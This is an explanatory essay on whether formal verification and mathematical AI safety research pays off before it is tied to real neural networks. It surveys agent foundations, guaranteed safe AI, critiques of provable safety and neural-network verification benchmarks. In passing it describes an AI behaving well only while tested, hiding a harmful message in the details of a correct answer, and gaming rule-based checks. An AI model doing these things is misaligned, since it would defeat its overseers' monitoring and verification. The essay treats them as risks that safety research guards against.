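# Whether mathematical and formal-verification work on AI safety is productive before it is tied to current neural networks

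## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Mathematical work on AI safety uses definitions, theorems and proofs to make AI systems safe, or to understand how they could be unsafe. It includes formal verification, which means proving by machine-checkable deduction that a system, as mathematically described, meets a stated specification. It also includes theories of ideal reasoners, and attempts to calculate what a neural network will do from the numbers inside it. Much of this work began before anyone knew how it connected to the neural networks that companies now train and sell, and some of it still has no known connection. Researchers disagree about whether the work is productive before such a connection is known.

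A theorem by Richens and Everitt gives the disagreement a concrete form. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, explains the idea with an agent that must choose between two treatments for a patient. Treatment A can work only when a hidden variable is 1, and treatment B only when it is 0. An experimenter sets the variable to 1 with probability α, tells the agent α, and watches its choices as α rises. If the agent plays optimally and switches from B to A at α = 1/3, it must judge A to be twice as effective as B, because the two treatments' expected scores are equal at that point. Richens and Everitt apply this method to many changes to the environment. They prove that, for almost all decision problems of a certain class, an agent that stays within δ of the best possible score under every such change determines an approximate causal model of its environment. The model's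 error shrinks to zero as δ does.

An engineer might want to know what this theorem describes inside a trained language model. Levine says explicitly that the theorem does not settle how, or even whether, the agent represents the causal model internally. The proof also requires the agent's utility function, the numerical score that it pursues, and nobody has one for a language model. The training reward may not supply one, because a system trained to earn a reward often does not pursue that reward once it is in use. The theorem also covers only decisions that leave the rest of the environment unchanged, which rules out an agent that writes and runs code.

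In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) defends the field of that name, which is the mathematical study of idealised reasoners and decision makers, independent of how they are built. Altair describes spending days formulating and proving theorems, finds it hard to think of how an experiment would be relevant, and concedes that researchers are still working out which mathematical objects are the right ones. A commenter replied that researchers need experiments to find out whether a mathematical framework corresponds to anything real, and that a theorist who cannot think of one has no way to discover that the theory is wrong for its purpose. Altair and the commenter disagree about how much a correct proof is worth while its fit is unknown. Fit is the degree to which a theory's objects and assumptions correspond to something in trained neural networks.

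### Networks, specifications and proofs

In ordinary programming, a person writes the instructions. Cold Takes' *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”* uses the example of tic-tac-toe, where the programmer has to understand the game and write rules for where to move. Machine learning is more like searching through possible programs for one that scores well.

The programs in question are now mostly neural networks. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights; the largest networks have trillions. It is built from layers. A basic layer takes a list of numbers x and computes σ(Wx + b), where W and b hold the weights and σ is a fixed simple function, such as max(0, z), applied to each number separately. Training requires a loss, a number that measures how bad the outputs are. A language model predicts the next word or word fragment of a text, and its loss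 is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the one that came next. The loss is about 0.1 if that probability was 90% and about 4.6 if it was 1%. Gradient descent adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, w ← w − η∇L(w), where η sets the step size, and repeats this many times.

Developers choose the data, the loss and the shape of a neural network, but nobody writes down its behaviour, which depends on the weights that training produces. Many different settings of the weights fit the same data equally well but produce different behaviour on other inputs. Levine gives the standard example, from experiments by Langosco and colleagues, of an agent trained on a video game whose coin always sat at the right-hand end of the level. The agent had learned to move right rather than to seek the coin, and this became apparent only when the coin was somewhere else.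 More tests on the original kind of level would not have revealed the problem, which is one reason to want something stronger than testing.

A specification is a precise mathematical statement of what a system must or must not do. Some specifications are easy to write but nearly worthless. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by the maintainer of a widely used software-testing library, mentions the requirement that a model's probabilities lie between 0 and 1. "Do not harm the user" is not a specification until someone defines harm in terms that a proof can use. Even a modest specification can fail to capture what was intended. Levine imagines a tool that must either prove a proposed inequality or answer "unknown", and points out that it could return a valid proof of a weaker statement than the mathematician intended.

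A formal proof is a chain of steps from stated axioms, each permitted by a stated rule, so checking it takes no judgement. Its advantage over testing is that it can cover every possible input. Suppose a single unit computes max(0, z), and the specification is that its output is never negative. A million tests leave most inputs untried, but a proof covers them all with two cases. If z is negative, the output is 0. Otherwise, the output is z, which is not negative. This proof applies to the unit as mathematically described, but real computers round their numbers. *Formal Verification is Overrated* warns that a proof which treats a network's rounded numbers as exact may have no bearing on the network that actually runs.

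Long proofs contain mistakes, and proof assistants are designed to catch them. A proof assistant, such as Lean, is a program in which people or AI systems write proofs and a small trusted core checks every step. In 2019 Andrew Critch published a theorem about programs that reason about one another with limited computing time. In 2026 an AI model auditing open problems for Levine found a gap in the published proof. Critch corrected one of the theorem's hypotheses, and a version of the theorem now has a proof in Lean. That proof is part of a larger project by Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026). Their paper, *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, puts into Lean a theory of programs that read each other's source code before deciding whether to cooperate.

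So the deductions are about as secure as deductions can be. But the classical version of the theory assumes that each program sees its opponent's exact code. Duclaux and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since in practice one can often query a deployed model but not see its weights. They then extend the theory to programs with partial information. Lean can confirm that the conclusions follow from either set of assumptions, but not that a deployed model satisfies them.

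### Four kinds of work

People who argue about mathematics for AI safety often have different objects in mind.

Some researchers prove statements about a trained network itself, with its weights fixed. One such statement is that an image classifier gives the same label to every picture that differs from a given photograph by less than a set amount in each pixel.

Others prove things about ordinary software or other artefacts that surround the network or that it produces, rather than about the network itself. For example, a language model might write a sorting program together with a Lean proof that the program always puts its input in order.

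Theories of idealised agents are about reasoners defined mathematically, without reference to weights or training. The theorem about the two treatments is an example. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) describes agent foundations, the main body of such work, as an attempt to develop rigorous versions of some concepts that are still fuzzy, including intelligence, agency and optimisation.

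Mathematical theories of learned networks start instead from the training process, with the aim of deriving what it produces. For example, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli solved the training equations of networks with only linear layers, for suitably chosen starting weights. They showed that such a network learns the strongest patterns in its data first, so its error can fall in a series of sudden drops. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that such results are beginning to form a science, which they call learning mechanics.

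A few proposals belong to more than one of these lines of work. Guaranteed safe AI, proposed in 2024, would use a mathematical description of how a system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification and a verifier to produce a quantitative guarantee. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue formally that a system trained to approximate an ideal Bayesian reasoner could predict the behaviour of agents without being an agent itself. Their argument relies on an ideal, as work in agent foundations does, but it is meant for a system that would be trained.

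Confusing these kinds of work leads to bad arguments both for and against formal verification. One objection in *Formal Verification is Overrated* is that even a small model, with a few billion weights, is far too large for verification tools to handle usefully. This objection applies to proofs about trained networks. It does not apply to verified software written by AI, which the speaker broadly favours while denying that it can replace other work on AI safety. Success with software also does not carry over to networks, since a proof that a sorting program is correct gives no information about what else the network that wrote it might do.

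### Degrees of connection

A piece of theory can have no connection to current systems, a connection to toy networks, or a connection to deployed models.

A mathematical result has no connection to current neural networks when nobody has matched its objects to anything in a trained network of any size. A 1970 theorem by Conant and Ashby, which they interpreted as showing that the simplest good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, has been close to this position ever since. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) credits their paper with inspiring many people, but finds the theorem of no immediate use for neural networks because its premises are very unlikely to hold in real-world settings. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Everitt and Abel offer a replacement. They prove that if an agent can reach a wide enough range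 of multi-step goals, an algorithm can recover how its environment behaves from the agent's choices alone. For goals that chain n sub-goals together, the error is of order 1/√n. Because the method needs only the agent's behaviour, a connection to trained networks should be easier to look for, but the method doesn't show how the agent works internally.

A toy network is one that researchers train in order to study it. The best-known case is a small network trained to add whole numbers modulo p, as on a clock face with p hours. When researchers took it apart, they found a method built on Fourier analysis, with the corresponding waves visible in the weights. Levine distinguishes the theorem that this method gives right answers from the observation that training produces it, which a theorist could not have supplied by reasoning alone.

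Connections to deployed models are rarer. Simon and colleagues' examples include scaling laws, which are empirical formulas that engineers use to decide how to allocate computing power, and methods for tuning training settings on a small model and carrying them over to a large one. They also admit that theory plays little role in everyday deep learning practice.

Theories do move between these degrees, and practical use sometimes comes before any proof that the theory applies. Singular learning theory relates how well a model generalises to the geometry of the weight settings that fit its data. It is exact for an ideal Bayesian learner, but neural networks are trained by gradient descent, which is not such a learner, and connecting the two is still an open problem. Researchers nevertheless estimate the theory's central quantity in real networks, mostly small ones. According to Levine, related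 estimates have turned up tens of thousands of candidate structures in a language model with a billion weights.

### Three senses of "productive"

Research can be productive in the sense that it yields true results. There is little to dispute by that standard, because Duclaux and colleagues settled an open problem about two programs that reason about each other, and the Lean proof remains valid however AI develops.

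In a more demanding sense, research is productive if it changes what engineers do. Tuning methods that carry over from small models to large ones easily qualify. In the most demanding sense, research is productive if it lowers the risk of harm from AI. A result can change engineering without doing that. For example, tuning that takes less compute makes large models easier to build, which might as easily raise the risk as lower it.

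Altair accepts the most demanding standard, that the theorems should help people build powerful systems that are safe. The commenter who attacked the post also asked for something useful for AI safety in practice. They disagree about whether true results with no present connection to neural networks make it more likely that somebody will reduce the risk later.

### Two readings of one claim

Many people on both sides would agree that formal methods will become more useful once researchers understand how these methods fit with neural networks. They can agree because the claim can be read in two ways, with opposite implications for what to do.

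On the investment reading, mathematicians should work now so that their results are ready when the connection becomes clear. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that was long a leading proponent of agent foundations, took this view. Its *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* argues that foundational research that can be done today will make it easier to develop aligned systems, which reliably pursue the goals their makers intend. *MIRI's Approach* goes further, claiming that solving simplified versions of the problem will help design safer AI systems "regardless of their architecture". Altair's favourite precedent is the theory of computation, much of which Turing and others worked out before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer.

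The other reading is that researchers should first learn how networks work, and do the mathematics once they have something definite to apply it to. Simon and colleagues point out that steam engines came before thermodynamics and helped to motivate it. Adam Gleave, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, made a related point about safety problems in general in a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave*. He said that people say they have no idea how to solve some problem, but forget that it needs solving only once far better AI techniques are available to help. He still saw some value in laying foundations early.

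Both readings have good precedents, so precedents will not decide between them. More depends on whether knowledge of real networks would change the definitions a theorist starts from. If it would, theorems proved today may concern the wrong objects, and the investment loses much of its value however good the proofs are. Otherwise, waiting only wastes time. Altair's concession about the right mathematical objects therefore poses a difficulty for the investment reading. So does *My research agenda in agent foundations*, which lists among its open questions how to tell whether a given machine learning system is, or contains, an agent. But anyone who advises waiting has to assume there will be enough time between understanding the networks and needing the theorems.

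## What a safety proof guarantees and what it leaves open

Whether mathematicians should wait for a better understanding of neural networks depends partly on what they want to prove. Only some parts of a safety proof involve a network.

### Two gaps

A system can fail because it violates its specification, or because it meets a specification whose requirements or assumptions don't match the real world. *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety*, an essay by an advocate of formal methods in AI security, calls the first problem the spec-implementation gap and the second the world-spec gap.

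Suppose a program controls the heater in a tank of water. It takes a thermometer reading r, in degrees, and returns "off" if r > 50 and "on" otherwise. The specification is that the program returns "off" for every reading r ≥ 50. Tests at 20, 40, 60 and 80 degrees all pass. But anyone who tries to prove that the program meets the specification will get stuck at r = 50, where it returns "on". Once the programmer replaces > with ≥, a one-line proof shows that the program meets the specification for every possible reading.

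Now suppose the thermometer falls out of the tank and reads 20 while the water is at 90. The program returns "on", as the specification allows, and the water boils. Better code would not have prevented this, because the specification covered only the thermometer's readings, while the owner cared about the actual temperature of the water.

The owner can write a better specification, which requires the heater to be off whenever the water's true temperature T is at least 50. The program reads only r, so a proof needs an assumption that links T to r, for example that the thermometer is never wrong by more than 2 degrees. If the program switches the heater off at r ≥ 48, the specification can be proved under that assumption, because T ≥ 50 implies r ≥ 48. This theorem is about the water, but it is still useless when the thermometer is lying on the floor, because the assumption no longer holds.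 The world-spec gap is smaller and easier to see, but no proof will close the rest of it.

The proof also assumes that the computer runs the program faithfully. Attackers can use side channels, which are routes into a system through its physical behaviour, so *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* treats verification as one of several layers of defence. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) recommends that a formal system check the long mechanical part of an argument and that a person decide whether the question was the right one. In the tank example, somebody has to notice that the question should not have been about readings.

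### World model, specification and verifier

Guaranteed safe AI applies the same scheme to powerful AI systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) begins with the weaknesses of testing. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. A self-driving car may complete a million test miles without trouble, but other drivers may become more aggressive once they get used to such cars. A system that can recognise a test might also behave well only during the test.

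They want a guarantee of roughly this form: within model M, the probability of harm under policy π is at most ε. The policy π is the rule by which the AI system chooses its actions, and the world model M describes the effects of those actions. The safety specification defines what counts as harm, and the verifier has to establish the bound ε.

Without a world model, a specification can only relate a system's inputs to its outputs, as the first one for the heater did. Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models from level 0 to level 5. At level 0 there is no explicit model, only the assumptions contained in the training data. Level 1 is a trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect. At level 2, machine learning produces a range of causal models, and people check whether that range gives enough weight to models scientists have already proposed. At level 3, human experts audit the causal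 models in full. Level 4 requires a proof that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Level 5 again has no world model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world.

Engineers already build such models by hand for aircraft controllers. Nobody can do the same for the world economy, so Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to write or learn much of that model. People are especially hard to model, since an accurate model of human behaviour would itself be a generally intelligent system. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing the things each person might do, without assigning probabilities, and requiring the policy to be safe whichever of them happens.

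Levels of specification range from 0, which means no specification, to 7, which encodes everything that humans might want in every context. At level 1, a pool of human judges assesses safety, and at level 2, an opaque AI system interprets rules written in ordinary language. Level 3 uses handwritten rules for a few properties that are easy to formalise, roughly as familiar engineering does. A level 4 specification is a logical formula in which trained networks supply the meaning of some human concepts. At level 5, an AI system assembles the specification from parts that people have audited, and at level 6, people write comprehensive safety properties by hand.

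Engineers can sometimes specify what a whole system must do even when nobody can specify its parts. Dalrymple and colleagues build on earlier work on verified AI by Seshia and colleagues, who give the example of a car with automatic emergency braking. The car uses a neural network to detect obstacles in camera images. Nobody knows how to define "pedestrian" in pixels, but it is easy to define the requirement that the car keep a minimum distance from every object. Engineers can then work backwards from that requirement to find which of the network's mistakes would cause the car to violate it.

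The scale for verifiers has the most levels, from 0 to 10. Level 1 uses improvised tests, level 2 standard test sets, and level 3 randomised tests. Levels 4 and 5 use automated tools that keep altering the inputs in search of a failure. Levels 6 and 7 add a guarantee that the search would cover every input if it ran forever, and level 8 adds a formula for how much remains uncovered after a finite time. Level 9 gives an upper bound on the true probability of failure, relative to the world model, and includes formal proofs that this probability is zero. Level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read. Dalrymple and colleagues hold that strong guarantees need level 8 or above. They admit that reaching it is very laborious even for simple properties of ordinary software, but they hope that AI trained only on mathematics and computer science can do most of the work.

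### From the model to the world

The guarantee is about M, and M may be wrong. Let δ be the probability that M is wrong in a way that matters. If M is right, the probability of harm is at most ε. If M is wrong, the proof gives no information, and the probability of harm could be as high as 1. So

P(harm) ≤ (1 − δ) · ε + δ · 1 ≤ ε + δ.

Suppose the verifier proves that ε = 0.000001 and experts put δ at 0.05. The bound is then 0.050001, or about 5%. Lowering ε a thousandfold leaves the bound at about 5%, whereas halving δ almost halves it. The actual risk may be far lower, since a wrong model often does no harm, but the proof cannot show that it is. Somebody has to estimate δ from experience with the model, because no theorem supplies it.

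Dalrymple and colleagues do a similar calculation for a policy that runs for n steps. If the model is wrong with probability at most q at each step, a policy with a perfect proof stays safe with probability at least (1 − q)ⁿ. With q = 0.001, this lower bound is 99% over ten steps and 37% over a thousand. This is one reason to issue guarantees for short periods and renew them.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the proposal, describes a design that makes short guarantees more useful. A capable but not fully trusted controller runs alongside a simple, cautious backup. The verifier checks only that, over the next couple of steps, the system will stay in a state from which the backup could bring it to safety. If that check fails, the backup takes over. A monitor can also compare what happens with what M predicted and switch to the backup when the two differ.

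Monitoring seems useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee is conditional on M and monitoring checks whether M still holds. A critic disagreed in a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, writing that monitoring is an excellent idea but would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. The critic does have a point about the word "guaranteed", which suggests more than the ε + δ bound provides.

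### Provable safety as the only path

A year earlier, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) had made a stronger claim in *Provably safe systems*. They proposed building artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI with broad human-level abilities) that provably satisfies requirements people specify. They expected this to become feasible soon, with AI doing the verification and helping to work out what networks compute. In the abstract, they call this the only path that guarantees safe, controlled AGI. That is nearly true by definition if a guarantee means a proof. The subtitle, "the only path to controllable AGI", is a much bolder claim, because people might control a system without having proved that they can.

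Omohundro has defended the bolder version with Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every structure satisfying a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. He concludes that if a system is safe, a proof of its safety exists. But the axioms would have to include a description of the world, and there would be no proof if the system were safe in the actual world but unsafe in some other world that fits the same axioms. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a proof is short enough for anyone to find. Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Tegmark and Omohundro, are more cautious and say there may be other ways to get a quantitative guarantee, such as extracting an understandable policy from an opaque network.

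The best-known example from the 2023 proposal is the DNA synthesiser, a machine that makes DNA with whatever sequence the user enters. Tegmark and Omohundro want synthesisers that provably cannot make dangerous pathogens. Much of the later argument is about what such a proof would have to contain.

### Dickson's challenges

In 2024 Andrew Dickson published a detailed critique of both papers. The most basic objection is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to physical things. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool called PropCheck on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The tool ruled out certain failures caused by bugs in the code, but it could not guarantee that the landing would succeed or that the computer would not short-circuit. According to figures Dickson cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed and software accounts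 for roughly a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%. Makers of self-driving cars also use formal verification, applying it to the cars' internal models. They have spent heavily and have every reason to want a proof that their cars will not crash, but no car comes with one.

Omohundro replied that engineers can design systems whose safety is provable, so they need not verify existing ones. He compared this to bridge building, where engineers have precise rules and know where they apply, and most bridges stand for a very long time. Lean could check that a new design follows the rules, so nobody would have to trust the designer. A commenter objected that the rules work because designers want the bridge to stay up, and that an AI system trying to make it collapse could search for a design that satisfied every rule and still fell down.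 Omohundro accepted that present engineering practice would not withstand such an adversary, and he wants the formal models to include attackers.

The commenter's point also affects the arithmetic above, because the relevant δ is the probability that M is wrong in the situations the policy brings about. A system that searches hard for unusual plans may reach situations the makers of M never considered, so a value of δ estimated in ordinary use could be much too low.

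*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers Dickson differently, arguing that a model can be true without being exact. For example, a proof can rest on a model that specifies only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. Such a model is called a sound overapproximation because it allows for everything that could really happen, and usually more. Seshia and colleagues had already found the difficulty with this approach in traffic. If the model lets the other cars do anything, an accident is always possible and the verifier can never approve any policy. Engineers then have to exclude some behaviour as too unlikely, and they may be wrong about each exclusion. The method therefore works best where the range of possible behaviour is already narrow.

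Dickson also objects that the threats people worry about most are too complex to model. Proving that a new virus is harmless, Dickson argues, would require simulating the virus and a human body over a period of years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of this kind covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds makes the same objection about the DNA synthesiser and estimates that the proposal would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

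One commenter thought that Dickson was attacking a stronger proposal than the actual one, since the aim was to answer narrower questions about what a synthesiser makes. Omohundro described a version in which a government database or a regulatory committee would approve and digitally sign sequences, and the machine would refuse any unsigned sequence. The machine would erase its own cryptographic keys if someone tampered with it. The proof would then cover the cryptography and hardware, and whoever signs would remain responsible for the biology. This is far more feasible, but Dalrymple and colleagues do include the more ambitious version in their list of applications, as an AI agent that can verify, for a given sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a set bound.

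To show that a virus cannot infect people, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes comparing every protein the virus codes for with every protein on the surface of human cells and checking whether any pair would let the virus in. This requires a model of a tiny patch of cell membrane instead of a whole body. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, and the post concedes that the full plan is beyond current capabilities. The test covers only one route to harm, and Dickson mentions another, in which someone uses gene-editing tools to insert a sequence directly into human cells.

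A further challenge is that even a perfect model needs measurements of the world's starting state. Dickson points out that researchers at Google spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. The defenders answer that a bound often needs much less information than a prediction. Omohundro's example is a weight on a spring, which obeys m·x″ = −kx, where x is the weight's displacement, m its mass and k the stiffness of the spring. Without friction, the energy E = ½mv² + ½kx² never changes, where v is the speed. Since ½mv² cannot be negative, ½kx² can never exceed E, and so |x| ≤ √(2E/k) for all time. Anyone who knows an upper limit on the energy can therefore prove a limit on the weight's displacement without knowing where it started. This answer works for springs and for a fair amount of engineering, but a commenter doubted that complex cognitive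 systems built from neural networks have a quantity that gives such a convenient bound, and nobody in the exchange named one.

Dickson also argues that AI will not be able to help in time. AI may become good at finding proofs, but the hardest work is the modelling and specification that come first, on which human experts have already spent millions of hours. If only a superhuman system could finish that work, it would arrive along with the danger it was supposed to prevent. Goldhaber and Omohundro (2024), in *Provably Safe AI*, reported that many researchers expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD within about two years. That forecast has held up. Tegmark (2025), in a talk in *Provably Safe AI*, reported that the success rate of automated verification had risen from 68% to 96% in a single year. But Dickson had already granted that proving would get easier. For modelling,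 the defenders rely on AI assistants to draft parts of a world model and look for surprising consequences, while human experts audit the result. That is plausible for a power grid, but it is harder to see who could audit a model of how a population responds to propaganda.

Dickson's last challenge is that someone who receives a proof about a DNA synthesiser has to know that it describes the machine in the room, with the same circuits and no hidden additions. A user of an online chatbot cannot check whether a proof describes the system they are using. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes cryptographic authentication, which would tie a proof to a particular device, and adds that people would also need to trust that nobody had tampered with the hardware. Many memory chips, for instance, have a weakness known as Rowhammer, which lets an attacker flip stored bits by repeatedly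 accessing neighbouring rows. Omohundro thinks a full solution will probably need a formal model of the chip's physics. Answering Dickson would then require a further proof about the chip, which would rest on its own assumptions.

Dickson overstates the proposal in one respect, by describing its advocates as seeking failure rates of 0% for complex systems in the physical world. Martinez Suñe replied, correctly for the 2024 paper, that the framework relies on a quantified bound and not on a rate of zero. Most of Dickson's challenges still apply, though, because they are reasons to think that δ is large, and an honest bound on real-world harm has to include δ.

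### Has the problem only moved?

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues that a world model, a specification and a verifier only move the problem, because someone must now show that the world model matches the world. This objection connects most of the others. Hatfield-Dodds would prefer researchers to spend the time asking directly what could go wrong and why.

Dalrymple and colleagues have two answers. One is that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world that could be false, and a world model at least lets others inspect them. This is a real advantage. Once the assumption about the tank's thermometer was written down, somebody could think of fastening the thermometer in place.

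The other answer is that AI is most dangerous if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and a world predictable enough for that must also be predictable enough to model. This argument is weaker, because an attacker needs an accurate model of only one plan that works, while a verifier needs a model that covers every plan the system might choose. A commenter on Dickson's post gave an example from software. A programmer can prove that a program resists attack, because the proof concerns the program's own behaviour. To prove that the program will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server, they would need a description of every system it might contact and every way each could fail. Software is also the easy case, because its environment can in principle be known exactly.

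Hatfield-Dodds supported the research as part of a varied portfolio but declined an invitation to co-author the 2024 paper, and then offered to bet against some of the projects that Goldhaber and Omohundro had listed. One was a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it, which is a good test case because it is small, purely physical and has an obvious adversary. Omohundro declined to bet, but another co-author of the 2024 paper accepted, staking $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000. Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 unless there is a formally verified design whose proof rules out picking and someone has made at least three matching copies. If the locks exist, experts have until the end of 2027 to pick one. The co-author who took the bet later put their chance of winning below 10%, because they had expected at least one relevant project to start within six months and had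 seen none. In early December 2026 the first deadline was a few weeks away.

If the bet is lost, nobody will have built the lock in time, but building it may still be possible. Even so, the loss would be evidence against the idea that verified physical devices are an easy place to start.

### What can be built early

Much of the framework does not depend on how neural networks work. Engineers can now write world models for hardware, electrical grids and supply chains, and specifications for limited properties such as a safe voltage range. Proof checkers already exist. Dalrymple and colleagues stress that their approach does not depend on how the AI system was made, and that a guarantee would hold even if nobody could interpret the system.

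This independence is greatest when people verify an AI system's output instead of the system itself, because that requires no knowledge of its weights. Omohundro would require the AI to supply a program or simple controller with a proof that it meets the safety rules, and would let the AI do nothing dangerous without such a proof. A capable system might still hide a harmful message in the unimportant details of a correct answer. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests also requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, and this choice conveys at most one bit of information.

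Requiring safety proofs narrows the range of uses for an AI system. A commenter on Goldhaber and Omohundro's post thought that requiring them for every potentially dangerous task would almost certainly make a system cripplingly uncompetitive. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* concedes that the approach does not suit chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain for a formal definition of safety.

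Other parts of the framework cannot be finished without knowledge of real networks. If the policy π is a large network acting directly on the world, the verifier has to reason about its weights, which *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* dismisses as a nonstarter, largely because it would take too many resources. In the emergency-braking example, engineers can work out in advance which mistakes would be dangerous, but they have to examine the trained network to learn whether it makes them. The same difficulty arises when networks supply the world model or give meaning to terms in the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues also consider a rule that an AI must never give advice it believes to be harmful, and note that verifying it would require a reliable way to extract the system's beliefs.

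So the case for starting early is stronger for some parts of the framework than for others. A model of the grid written today should keep its value, because learning more about neural networks will not change what counts as a safe voltage. But a specification that refers to a network's beliefs may have to be rewritten, because further research could well change what researchers mean by the term. Tegmark's own proposals have shifted towards the parts that don't require knowing more about neural networks. By November 2025 Tegmark was recommending that developers use powerful networks to write formally verified code instead of deploying the networks directly.

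## How far proofs about trained neural networks reach

Researchers in network verification start from a trained network, so their formal work has always been connected to real neural networks. If that connection were enough to make mathematics useful for safety, their work should already be useful for the most capable systems.

Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, describe the usual form of a specification, in which every input that meets a precondition must produce an output that meets a postcondition. The most common example is local robustness, which requires a classifier to give the same label to every picture close enough to a given one.

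### Bounds and cases

A two-unit network is enough to show how the proofs work. Let y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z) and x lies between 0 and 1. The specification is that y is never negative.

Bound propagation starts from the range of the input and computes a range for each unit. Its simplest form, interval arithmetic, tracks only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. Here ReLU(x) lies in [0, 1]. Since x − 0.5 lies in [−0.5, 0.5], ReLU(x − 0.5) lies in [0, 0.5]. The lowest possible difference is 0 − 0.5 and the highest is 1 − 0, so y lies in [−0.5, 1]. These bounds are correct, but they don't prove the specification, and they are wider than the true range of [0, 0.5]. The lower bound of −0.5 comes from setting x to 0 in the first term and to 1 in the second, although x can have only one value at a time.

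Splitting the problem at x = 0.5 removes the slack. If x is at most 0.5, the second unit outputs 0, so y = x, which is not negative. If x is at least 0.5, both units pass their inputs on unchanged, so y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. These two cases cover every input, so together they prove the specification.

The difficulty is that the number of cases can double with each unit whose input can have either sign. With n such units there may be 2ⁿ cases, which for 300 units is about 2 followed by 90 zeros.

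Better bounds reduce the need to split. Suppose a unit's input z ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u. Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe a method that encloses the unit between two straight lines, ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l) and ReLU(z) ≥ αz, for any α from 0 to 1. In the example, the upper line gives ReLU(x − 0.5) ≤ 0.5x, so y ≥ x − 0.5x = 0.5x, which is never negative. The lower line with α = 1 gives y ≤ 0.5. The method finds the exact range of y without splitting because the bounds are written in terms of x, which preserves how each term depends on it.

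Larger networks are harder to verify, and even straight-line bounds get looser with each layer. Most leading tools therefore use branch and bound. They compute bounds, split a case into smaller ones only where the bounds don't settle whether the property holds, and then compute the bounds again.

Any verifier for ReLU networks will probably be slow on some of them. In an appendix to *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues prove that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a given property is NP-complete. Their proof encodes a logic puzzle called 3-SAT as a network. The puzzle consists of many clauses, each with three true-or-false statements, and the task is to decide whether some assignment makes at least one statement true in every clause. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + c)) is 1 when any of a, b and c is true and 0 otherwise,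 so a few units can represent each clause. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every such puzzle, which would settle the P versus NP problem. The theorem concerns the hardest networks, though, and the ones that engineers train may be much easier to verify.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

Katz and colleagues tested their method on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. The original design looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. Engineers had replaced the table with 45 small networks that together needed less than 3 megabytes. Each network had 300 ReLU units and took five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. Each network scored five possible instructions, from "clear of conflict" to a strong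 turn.

Earlier tests of the system had simulated 1.5 million encounters, but they could not rule out a bad instruction somewhere between the tested points. Before Reluplex, specialised verification tools had managed networks with only 10 to 20 hidden units. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems, by letting a unit's output be temporarily inconsistent with its input and correcting this later. It splits a unit into two cases only after five corrections. Once it had split about a tenth of the units, the bounds often determined which case applied to each of the others.

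Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. One was that a network never gives a "clear of conflict" instruction in a specified set of situations with another aircraft directly ahead. They proved this for 42 networks in a total of about eight hours. Another was that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. They proved this for 41 networks in a total of about 110 hours, and ran out of time on the other four. For one property, the tool found an input on which a network contradicted the original table. Simulations had already shown signs of this error, and the plan was to correct it by retraining.

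Another property failed on 35 networks for a different reason. It required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring instruction when the other aircraft is far away and slow. The networks were strongly biased toward repeating their previous instruction, which the engineers decided was acceptable. So even for a well-understood task with five physical inputs, experts wrote a specification stricter than they wanted.

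This work is productive in that it changes what engineers do. It also gets good feedback, because anyone can run the network on a counterexample and see whether the tool was right.

### The competition in 2026

The ACAS Xu networks are now a standard test. Verification researchers have held an annual competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on the latest one in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Thirteen tools competed on 3,618 problems, each made up of a network, a property and a time limit. The limit for each ACAS Xu problem was 116 seconds, although some of these problems originally took days to solve.

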